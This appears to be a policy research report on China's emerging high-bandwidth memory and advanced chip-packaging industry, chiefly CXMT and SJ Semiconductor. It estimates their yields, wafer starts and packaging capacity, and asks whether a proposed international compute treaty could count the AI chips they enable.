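# Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging as an unmonitored source of AI compute under a treaty

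## Why would an AI treaty watch memory and packaging, and why is China the gap?

Artificial intelligence (AI) chips, which are used to train and run AI systems, are packages of several pieces of silicon. Two of the hardest steps in making them are producing the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor and joining the two, which is called advanced packaging. For years, a handful of companies in South Korea, the United States and Taiwan did nearly all of this work. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on this concentration, because governments can count most of the world's new AI chips by monitoring those companies. China is now developing its own HBM and advanced packaging, and AI chips that use both can reach a data centre without any foreign company having supplied the memory or packaging or recorded a sale.

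### The parts of a chip and the order of production

A die is a single piece of silicon, and "chip" can mean either a die or the whole finished device. In a finished AI chip, the logic die, or processor, does the calculating, while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the data and moves it to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon, which does no computing but connects them with thousands of fine copper wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight units of HBM in this way, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

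Production starts with wafers, the thin silicon discs on which a factory prints many dies at once. Companies state a plant's capacity in wafer starts per month, meaning the number of wafers that enter production each month. Processors and memory are made on separate wafers, usually in different companies' plants.

HBM begins as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through the DRAM wafers and fills them with copper so that signals can pass from one die to the next. It then thins the wafers, cuts them into dies and assembles the dies into a stack, usually eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. ServeTheHome reports that the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix tests each stack before packaging, because a bad one would ruin an expensive package. SemiAnalysis identifies the tools for making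 the vertical connections as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. A large DRAM maker that obtains those tools therefore has much of what it needs to produce HBM.

Packaging comes last. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*, the plant first makes the interposer, then mounts the processor and the HBM stacks on it, and finally attaches the assembly to a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Epoch AI assumes that about five months pass between starting the memory wafers and finishing the chip.

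Some of the product fails at every step, and yield is the share that works. If defects fall evenly over a wafer with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* without defects is roughly e^(−*DA*), so yield drops exponentially as dies grow. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Losses also multiply from step to step, because a package needs a good processor, good memory stacks and good connections between them. An outsider who knows how many wafers a plant starts, but not its yields, can estimate an output several times too high or too low.

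### What a compute treaty limits

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits AI development by counting, locating and monitoring AI chips. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. It proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). It would also require any group of connected or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be kept in a declared, monitored facility.

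An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip first shipped in 2022. The draft sets it at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. The unit is used to add up the computing power of different chips. For example, Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950DT at about half an H100, comparing the two in an 8-bit format.

The limit on training and the limit on clusters depend on each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running in the 8-bit format at half their theoretical speed, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, 1,600 would need about a week. Such a treaty can therefore fail because of a tiny fraction of the world's chip production, which is why its designers care so much about uncounted chips.

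Some of those chips exist already. Scher and colleagues argue that this old stock matters even if new production soon dwarfs it, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Parties would begin with declarations, which are formal statements to their treaty partners of the relevant sites, stocks and production. They would then look for anything the declarations left out.

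A treaty needs to count new chips because hidden ones are hard to find. If the parties track all new production, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. Without a count, they would have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has chillers much like those of a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also preferred tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one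 training run over many sites.

Factories also matter for breakout, which means building forbidden capacity before others can respond, either secretly or after leaving a treaty. An AI chip lasts a few years, but a factory can supply new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues especially worry about a country that joins a treaty, builds up a chip supply chain as a member, and then withdraws.

### The case for watching a few firms

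Monitoring these parts is feasible only because few companies can make them. An allied-vendor chokepoint is a production step controlled by a few firms in the United States and allied countries, whose sales governments can watch or stop. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, uses a standard index that sums the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. HBM scores 4,174. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron share that market, and the largest holds about 57 percent. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, the square of TSMC's 90 percent share. Chip-design software, which also has three main firms, scores only 2,030.

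Processor manufacturing is just as concentrated, with 92 percent of the most advanced production in Taiwan. It is a worse place to count AI chips, however, because the same kind of plant also makes phone and computer processors. In separate work on supply constraints, Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, by value, in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. Most HBM stacks therefore end up in AI chips, unlike most advanced processor wafers. Scher and colleagues also list a large amount of HBM among the features an inspector could use to recognise an AI chip.

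HBM is an imperfect marker of AI chips. Epoch AI believes that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, built for the less memory-intensive part of running AI models, uses a slower and more common type of memory, so counting only HBM stacks would miss it. The draft treaty would also monitor processor fabrication, and packaging remains a useful second count.

Koopmanschap and Barten make the most confident version of the chokepoint argument. In their scheme, the parties track every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its place in a monitored facility, refuse transfers to anyone outside the treaty, and halt production at any plant they cannot track. They expect this to be sufficient "as of today", partly because "only three firms" produce HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). If tracking fails, they say, governments could stop production altogether because so few plants are involved. They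 also think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years.

Scher and colleagues were more careful eight months earlier. They too call monitoring existing chip production quite feasible, with two or three companies dominating HBM, but they add that China has an "emerging domestic supply chain" that already produces some notable AI chips. Their colleague Peter Barnett treats dispersion as a danger in its own right. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he lists losing the ability to track new chips among the ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and judges that this loss of tracking would be difficult to reverse.

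### What changes when the plant is Chinese

The premise that only three firms make HBM is out of date. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM producer, also makes it, and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, has started to. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, with yields of just 20 to 30 percent. In packaging, Chinese chip designers who want an alternative to CoWoS can use SJ Semiconductor, which the chip foundry SMIC and the packaging firm JCET founded in 2014.

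A fourth and a fifth HBM maker matter to a treaty even though Chinese output is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of old chips outside monitoring is what counts, and the same applies to new chips. Their draft allows no unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

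Even with a few Chinese sites added, there are still few enough plants that inspectors could in principle cover them all, so Koopmanschap and Barten's argument holds in that respect. But enforcement would no longer be independent of China. The governments of South Korea, Taiwan and the United States can order their own companies to open their books or stop a production line, but only Beijing can do that at a Chinese plant. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and with Chinese plants in the supply chain, that question becomes the central difficulty.

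Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips China could build when the parts come from foreign suppliers, an ability they could lose if China makes the parts itself. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese buyers had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each holding 16 gigabytes, before American restrictions on HBM sales took effect. A 910C carries 128 gigabytes, or eight such stacks, so the stockpile could equip at most about 1.6 million of these chips, before any packaging losses. Anyone with the sellers' records can make this estimate without going to China. Sellers can be deceived, as when Huawei obtained roughly $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through a front company, but investigators could still work from TSMC's order records.

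A stack from CXMT leaves no such record abroad. This is a problem for a treaty because each Chinese plant that replaces an allied one removes a place where others can count chips without China's consent. As long as every chip needs a foreign part, the supply of that part caps the total, and others can still count a chip with Chinese packaging and Korean memory by its memory. The cap disappears only when China replaces the last foreign part. For chips with both Chinese memory and Chinese packaging, which can be called the domestic channel, no count of either part exists outside China.

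Consent matters most when a treaty breaks down. If China withdrew, inspectors would have to leave the Chinese plants and stop counting that day, but a count at SK Hynix would continue.

### Unmonitored, but not secret

A plant can be unmonitored without being secret. Its neighbours, investors and rivals may all know where it is, but no treaty partner has the right to verify how much it makes or who receives its output. Other governments would need intelligence work to find a secret plant, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert plant for frontier AI chips infeasible today, given the size and complexity it would need.

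CXMT is widely covered in the press, but its investors learned almost nothing about its HBM plans when it went public. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* recounts that the company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026 and ended its first day as the most valuable company on the mainland market, worth about $487 billion. The press also reports its server memory contracts with ByteDance and Tencent and its plans for a Shanghai factory two to three times the size of its Hefei headquarters. The company's prospectus names three projects, all for DRAM and none dedicated to HBM, and describes roughly 28 billion yuan of the proceeds, nearly half, only as working capital. Three months later, CXMT was reported to be about to start HBM3E production.

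SJ Semiconductor's prospectus for its April 2026 listing has a similar gap. It identifies the company's largest client only as "customer A", whose share of revenue rose from 40.56 percent in 2022 to 74.40 percent in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). Stock-market rules require a company to warn shareholders that it depends on one buyer, but a treaty partner would want the buyer's name, the number of packages and where they went. JCET is better known, and The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) calls it China's top packaging firm, but its prominence does not give foreign governments a count of its AI packages either.

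Analysts fill such gaps with models. Epoch AI takes CXMT's HBM wafer starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates and then assumes that Huawei receives 75 percent of the resulting memory in 2026. These are reasonable guesses for comparing two companies, but a treaty partner cannot use them to show that a few thousand chips are missing. It would need the plant's own production and shipping records and a way to check them on site. Without those, even a plant whose location is well known could supply a secret data centre.

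## How much high-bandwidth memory can China make?

China makes little HBM today, but its DRAM industry is large enough to make far more. CXMT, by far the biggest Chinese producer, began making HBM3E in late 2026 and still scraps most of what it starts. The best public estimate is that its plants now start about 30,000 wafers a month for HBM. That number comes from an analyst's forecast, and nobody outside China has checked it.

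### What CXMT makes today

The three leading makers have already moved on to HBM4, while CXMT is still working on the two previous generations, HBM3 and HBM3E. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis study from June 2026, Wang, Xie and Patel judged that CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-die HBM3 stacks reliably and had more trouble with twelve-die stacks. They thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, because chip designers would want the newer memory by 2027.

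At the end of August, The Information reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities (*China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). Tom's Hardware called this risk production, an early run started before customers have approved the product (*CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*). Two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027, when CXMT plans to expand output.

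Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026) reports an estimate that CXMT's HBM3E yields are only 20 to 30 percent. Two people familiar with the company's plans compared this with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT had sent customers a standard version and one with changes meant to raise the yield.

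Such losses would normally stop a company from starting to sell a product, but CXMT is going ahead because Chinese designers cannot get enough memory for their AI chips. Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei, Cambricon and a few start-ups to adopt CXMT's HBM, though they believe Chinese designers would still prefer foreign HBM3 if they could find it.

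The latest reports conflict on how far production has come. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) said on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Ten days later, Morgan Stanley estimated that CXMT had begun mass production in November, with a yield of about 40 percent, according to *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026). Both could be right. "Mass production" may mean only that a company has begun making a product for sale, and on Epoch AI's five-month assumption, wafers started in November would not become finished AI chips until April. The second-quarter shares of HBM revenue that Reuters quotes for SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron add up to 101 percent after rounding, so CXMT had no visible share of the world market by mid-2026.

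Huawei's own HBM makes China's output harder to count. Downing reports that Huawei ships this memory without saying where it comes from, and Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design that departs from the industry standard. The memory that reaches data centres under Huawei's name may therefore include some of CXMT's output, but it may also include smuggled Korean memory.

### How the losses multiply

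HBM production has two yields. The front-end yield is the share of DRAM dies that pass electrical tests on the wafer, and the back-end yield is the share of assembled stacks that work. For CXMT's HBM3E, HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives 30 percent and 70 percent. The overall yield is their product:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, or about 20 percent.

About 300 of every 1,000 dies on the wafers pass the test. They are enough for 37 stacks of eight, of which about 26 work. The working stacks contain just over 200 of the 1,000 dies.

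The Hungarian site is a weak source for this split. It credits Reuters, but Reuters gave only the overall range. The site also describes the 70 percent as an improvement on the 30, although stacking can only lose dies. Still, Wang and colleagues had used nearly the same figures in a model four months earlier. For eight-die HBM3, they assumed yields of 35 percent at the front end and 70 percent at the back end, or about 25 percent overall.

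In the paper's model, CXMT loses far more dies in fabrication, where 65 percent fail, than in stacking, which the paper calls the major obstacle. An HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die and has to meet stricter requirements, so a defect is more likely to ruin it. During stacking, dies crack, warp or bond badly, and a single bad layer can waste seven good dies.

Yield falls further with taller stacks. If every layer has the same chance of bonding successfully and failures are independent, a 70 percent yield with eight layers implies a success rate of 0.70^(1/8), or about 95.6 percent, per layer. At that rate, only about 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall from 21 to about 18 percent. The real drop would probably be larger, since heat and mechanical stress also increase with height.

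The two yield stages may also explain why the two banks' estimates differ. Two days before Morgan Stanley's report, Nomura estimated CXMT's yield after final testing at about 25 percent, as 장 notes. If Morgan Stanley's 40 percent covers only the front end, a back-end yield of 70 percent would reduce it to 28 percent, close to Nomura's figure. If it covers finished stacks, Morgan Stanley's estimate implies about 60 percent more memory from each wafer than Nomura's.

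Yields this low are common early in a product's life and may not last. People in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50 to 70 percent in the second quarter of 2027, according to 장. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10 to 20 percent when they began making HBM3E in 2024, though neither company publishes its yields. An increase from 20 to 70 percent would give CXMT three and a half times as many stacks from the same number of wafers. Treaty partners who counted only wafers would miss that growth, and a plant could hide it by understating its yield.

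### How many wafers go into HBM

Most public estimates of China's future HBM output depend on one series of numbers. Wang and colleagues estimate how many wafers CXMT starts each month, and how many of them are for HBM:

| End of year | All DRAM, wafer starts per month | HBM, wafer starts per month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
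| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT's accounts give some support to the 2025 figure. Ordinary types of DRAM brought in about 99 percent of that year's revenue of $8.6 billion, which leaves at most about $86 million for HBM and everything else. The later figures are forecasts that depend on politics as well as engineering. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and CXMT currently earns a higher margin on it, so on its own the company would have good reason to make little HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push it to make more so that China's AI chip designers have enough. Beijing could push harder than they expect, but CXMT would still need more of the tools that make the vertical connections, some of which are foreign.

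The press has also reported a figure of 60,000 wafers a month for HBM, or 20 percent of CXMT's capacity. That implies a total capacity of 300,000 wafers a month, which fits the three main plants of about 100,000 each described in EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026). The SemiAnalysis forecast differs mainly on timing. In that forecast, CXMT is still just short of 60,000 at the end of 2027 and devotes 20 percent of its capacity to HBM only at the end of 2028.

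The 60,000 figure is best read as a plan, and CXMT appears to be behind schedule. 장 reports that the opening of its 17.1-billion-yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. In early November, another Korean journalist, 고 (2026), found in *중CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* that CXMT was advancing in ordinary DRAM but failing to narrow the gap with Samsung and SK Hynix in HBM.

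Much of the confusion about China's HBM capacity comes from comparing different quantities. A company may plan for 60,000 wafers a month, install equipment for fewer, and start fewer still because ordinary DRAM is more profitable or the stacking line is behind schedule. If it starts 30,000 and its overall yield is 25 percent, its working stacks contain only 7,500 wafers' worth of dies. The press could report any of these numbers as CXMT's "HBM capacity", though the largest is eight times the smallest.

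Epoch AI treats the SemiAnalysis figures as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and then allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. These two adjustments cut its estimate of what Huawei can build with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. By this method, only about 90,000 wafers' worth of memory would have reached finished chips by the end of the year, compared with the 360,000 wafers given by multiplying the monthly rate of 30,000 by twelve.

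Even CXMT's total output is uncertain. Li (2026), in *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*, gives the same total as SemiAnalysis for the end of 2026. But TechSpot's *CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026), based on a report by Citrini Research, gives a figure twice as high. If CXMT currently made 720,000 wafers a month, its output would be nearly double SemiAnalysis's estimate for Micron, which CXMT is supposedly still trying to catch, so the figure may be a forecast or cover more than a month.

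### The smaller makers

Besides CXMT, XMC is the only Chinese company in Epoch AI's model of HBM production through 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. That would mean about 3,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026, but XMC could be making a good deal more or less.

Epoch AI expects two other DRAM makers, JHICC and SwaySure, to have meaningful HBM capacity at the end of the decade. YMTC, China's main producer of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, already makes its flash with hybrid bonding, a technique useful for HBM. Hybrid bonding joins layers of silicon directly by their copper pads, without the solder that HBM stacks normally use. There is no sign yet that YMTC produces HBM in volume.

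Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total DRAM capacity by 2030. If it also used more than 30 percent of its wafers for HBM, its HBM capacity would be about ten times the level at the end of 2026. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by 2030. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case of 2 million, with 30 percent, or 600,000 wafers a month, used for HBM. That is about 18 times the estimate for the end of 2026. Much of this capacity would belong to companies that produce almost no HBM today, so a declaration that covered only CXMT would soon be out of date.

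### What each kind of source can know

CXMT's published accounts are the most dependable source on its past sales, because a listed company is legally responsible for them. They are nearly useless for judging its HBM production, and Wang and colleagues note that the prospectus never mentions HBM. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) covers the company's first half-year results since its listing, which show a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan. With profits that large, CXMT could run an HBM line that loses most of its dies without visibly affecting its results.

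Leaks fill part of the gap. Employees, suppliers and customers can know yields and delivery dates that a company would not publish, but each sees only part of the business, and some have reasons to exaggerate or play down its progress. The news in August and October came from two unnamed people each time, and other outlets have repeated it since, so even ten articles with the same number may rest on a single conversation. Leaked information also goes out of date quickly. On 7 December, EconoTimes still gave 20 to 30 percent as CXMT's current yield, without mentioning Morgan Stanley's newer estimate.

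A teardown is much harder to dispute. Engineers who open a finished chip can identify who made its memory, as they did with Huawei's Ascend 910C. A teardown of the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip that uses HBM, could show whether CXMT supplies that memory. But engineers can't tell from a few chips how many others exist, and they have to wait until the chip is on sale.

The only estimates of how much HBM China can make come from analysts' models, which combine accounts, leaks and knowledge of the production process, and fill the gaps with judgement. Agreement between models is weak evidence when they share inputs, as Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's do, and errors carry over from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC can supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, each with four 24-gigabyte stacks. Tom's Hardware gives 24 gigabytes as the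 size of an eight-die HBM3E stack, and CXMT was only just starting limited production of HBM3E in the last two months of that year. The estimate therefore looks too high, unless CXMT was already making a custom stack of that size for Huawei.

### The range a negotiator could defend

The most defensible estimate for the end of 2026 is that CXMT starts 30,000 wafers a month, with an overall yield between 20 and 40 percent. If each wafer holds 500 HBM dies, a round number that roughly reproduces Epoch AI's results, it has enough for 62.5 stacks of eight, of which 12.5 to 25 would work. At 30,000 starts a month, CXMT would eventually produce 375,000 to 750,000 good stacks a month.

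Output for all of 2026 is much lower than that rate suggests. Epoch AI's method implies 90,000 wafers, which would give about 1.4 million stacks at a 25 percent yield. If each stack held 24 gigabytes, they would contain about a sixth as much memory as China's stockpile of 13 million foreign stacks.

CXMT's monthly output could be well outside the central range. If its expansion had stalled at the late-2025 level of 5,000 wafers a month, with a 20 percent yield, it would make only about 62,500 stacks a month. If it had met the plan for 60,000 wafers a month and reached a 40 percent yield, it would make 1.5 million, 24 times as many. The delays in Shanghai and the reports of limited production make the high figure unlikely for now, but the central range could pass it within a year. At SemiAnalysis's figure of 55,000 wafers a month for the end of 2027 and a 50 percent yield, CXMT would make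 about 1.7 million stacks a month.

A negotiator can therefore defend 375,000 to 750,000 stacks a month as the likely range, but would need to plan for up to 1.5 million until China allows someone to check. Even the lowest figure, 62,500 stacks a month, matters when the limit is 16 H100-equivalents. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for more than 7,000 AI chips a month, before packaging losses.

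## How much can China's packaging plants assemble, and for whom?

China's packaging plants can probably assemble more AI chips than its memory makers can supply with HBM, at least until 2028. One company, SJ Semiconductor, does most of the country's packaging that resembles TSMC's CoWoS, and trade reports link it to Huawei. Three larger packaging companies, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, are also expanding, but they mostly package other kinds of chips. No public data show how many AI chips any of the four assembles.

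### SJ Semiconductor

CoWoS is a type of 2.5D packaging, in which dies sit side by side on an interposer instead of on top of each other as in 3D packaging. SJ Semiconductor had about 85 percent of mainland China's 2.5D revenue in 2024, according to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (Chen and Li, 2025), a broker's digest of the company's prospectus. The company's revenue from packages that combine several dies rose from 86 million yuan in 2022 to 2.08 billion in 2024.

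SJ Semiconductor mass-produces packages with silicon interposers up to three times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, according to its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026). Epoch AI puts that printable area at about 850 square millimetres and TSMC's 2026 limit at 5.5 times as much. In the first half of 2026, SJ Semiconductor finished developing a process for six times the printable area, which uses small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer, but it does not yet list the bridge technique as in mass production.

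SJ Semiconductor's current monthly capacity is not public. Its prospectus gives only planned additions, which Chen and Li list as 16,000 wafers a month for multi-chip packaging and 4,000 for 3D packaging. Some of the 16,000 would go to a technique that the company also uses for phone processors. A mid-2025 forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, put the world's 2026 capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging at 1.313 million wafers, with 28 percent of it "CoWoS-like". That 28 percent is about 31,000 wafers a month, a rough ceiling for SJ Semiconductor because the total also includes the American firm Amkor and others.

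The evidence linking SJ Semiconductor to Huawei is consistent but comes from one publisher, DIGITIMES, which reported that the company had received orders from Huawei. Also in DIGITIMES, Li's *HiSilicon ally SJ Semi taps domestic lithography to scale advanced packaging output* calls SJ Semiconductor a major packaging and testing partner of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, and Wang's *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner* describes the company similarly. The prospectus's unnamed "customer A," which accounted for 74.40 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025, is probably Huawei.

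The accounts also show that customer A buys more than AI packaging. SJ Semiconductor's revenue in that half-year was 3.18 billion yuan, so customer A paid about 2.36 billion. Multi-chip packaging for all customers brought in only 1.78 billion, so at least 580 million yuan of customer A's spending went on other services, such as putting tiny metal connection bumps on wafers or packaging simpler chips. That would fit Huawei, which designs phone processors as well as AI chips. Because of this mix, knowing the customer's name and total spending would not be enough to work out how many AI chips it received.

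SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, sold its 55.87 percent stake in SJ Semiconductor for $397 million in 2021, but the two companies still work closely together. The Star says many observers saw the sale as a way to protect the packaging company from American restrictions.

### JCET, Tongfu and Huatian

JCET is the world's third-largest chip packaging company. Across all types of chips, it had about 12 percent of the global packaging market in 2025 and more than 35 percent of China's, according to Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion*. In 2.5D packaging, JCET and all its domestic rivals except SJ Semiconductor together had about 15 percent of mainland revenue in 2024, according to Chen and Li's figures. JCET helped found SJ Semiconductor, but that is at most an indirect link to Huawei. JCET has not published a monthly capacity for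 AI packages.

TrendForce's *China's OSATs Step Up* (2026) (OSATs are contract packaging and testing firms) names the American chip designer AMD and the Chinese carmaker BYD as strategic customers of Tongfu, the second-largest Chinese packager. Huatian's largest project of 2026, in Nanjing, is for packaging the controller chips of storage drives and other memory. Neither company has a publicly documented contract to package Huawei's AI chips, and neither gives a separate capacity figure for packages with HBM.

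Epoch AI nevertheless counts packaging as one of China's strengths, because JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience assembling chips for other companies. Asia Times considers packaging relatively immune to American technology restrictions, unlike wafer fabrication. Experience with ordinary packages gives these companies trained staff, clean rooms and customers if they decide to build a 2.5D line, but it is no substitute for a working one.

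A packaging line owned by Huawei would be harder to track than any of these, because Huawei has no public shareholders and publishes no prospectus. SemiAnalysis reports that the company is building its own chip factories. None of the packaging projects that TrendForce named in mid-2026 is in Huawei's name.

### The 2026 expansion

Chinese companies announced or began an unusual number of packaging projects in 2026. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counted nearly ten between May and July, worth almost 40 billion yuan. The table shows the five largest it names, along with SJ Semiconductor's two projects and Tongfu's share sale in January.

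| Company | Site | Billion yuan | Timing | Stated uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor | Lingang, Shanghai | 10 | Construction began 29 June | AI and data-centre chips |
| SJ Semiconductor | Jiangyin | 9.8 | Construction began 12 May | Wafer processing, wafer-level and multi-chip packaging |
| JCET | Lingang, Shanghai | 7.8 | First phase due late 2028 | AI, memory, cars |
| Forehope | Yuyao, Ningbo | 10.3 | Eight years | AI in devices, cars, analogue chips |
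| Union Semiconductor | Jiading, Shanghai | At least 7.5 | Launched 13 July | AI servers |
| Tongfu | Four projects | 4.4 | About three years each | Memory, cars, computing, communications |
| HKC | Shaoxing | 4 | Agreement signed 17 July | Car chips, power and analogue chips |
| Huatian | Nanjing | 3 | Under way | Storage and memory controllers |

TrendForce describes its count as incomplete, and its total is too low. The eight projects it names add up to 36.1 billion yuan. None belongs to SJ Semiconductor, whose two projects would bring the sum to about 56 billion.

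Little of this money will add capacity soon. In *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*, Shen (2026) reports that the first phase of JCET's plant, which includes the building and its equipment, is due to be completed in the second half of 2028. JCET will time the second phase according to demand, and Yicai notes that it did not disclose a product mix or planned capacity. TrendForce reports that Tongfu's money will mainly expand processes it already uses. SJ Semiconductor's listing raised a net 4.78 billion yuan in April, and its 10-billion-yuan project in Lingang will add 3D packaging. In *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*, Li (2026) also links this packaging to AI and data-centre chips.

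TSMC is far ahead in volume. In its study of supply constraints, Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 for the end of 2026. SJ Semiconductor's planned additions of 20,000 would equal less than a quarter of the 2026 figure. But TSMC had 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of 2023, so its capacity grew about fivefold in two years. Packaging capacity can therefore grow quickly when customers are waiting, though Chinese companies may not be able to match TSMC's pace.

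### Whether packaging or memory is scarcer

A finished AI chip needs both HBM and packaging capacity, so the scarcer of the two limits output. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will be the limit through 2028, and says its estimates of Chinese production are upper bounds if packaging or processors run out first. But Li (2026), in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, sees the bottleneck shifting to packaging and testing.

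Package size gives a rough estimate of how many HBM stacks each packaging wafer would use. If each AI chip needs an interposer of 1,700 square millimetres, twice the largest area that can be printed at once, a standard 300-millimetre wafer yields about 25 interposers after allowing for waste at the edge. Each interposer would have room for the two processor dies of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, each about 400 square millimetres, and its four HBM stacks. Each wafer would therefore use about 100 HBM stacks.

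At the end of 2026, CXMT will likely make 375,000 to 750,000 good stacks a month, which would need only 3,750 to 7,500 packaging wafers a month. Chips with foreign HBM or other kinds of memory need packaging too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026. If every chip needed an interposer of this size, and 80 percent of packages worked (Epoch AI's assumption for earlier production), they would take about 6,250 wafers a month. That is about 7 percent of the capacity DIGITIMES forecast for TSMC.

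SJ Semiconductor's results also suggest that packaging lines are not the main limit. Its revenue from multi-chip packaging grew only 2.61 percent year over year in the first half of 2026, although Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip production to nearly double over the full year. The company says demand is still rising but "core materials" for this type of packaging are in short supply. It does not name the materials, which may include HBM or the substrates under the packages. Lower prices, work going to competitors, or Huawei's plan to release the 950DT only late in the year could also explain the slow growth. So could full production lines, though the company does not mention this.

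In September 2025, SemiAnalysis named HBM as the bottleneck and estimated that SMIC and Huawei could make enough processor dies for tens of millions of Ascend chips a year if they used all their advanced capacity for those dies. Li's argument is stronger as a forecast. JCET's investment shows that the company expects demand for packaging to grow, but its plant is not due until late 2028, so the investment is weak evidence of a shortage in 2026.

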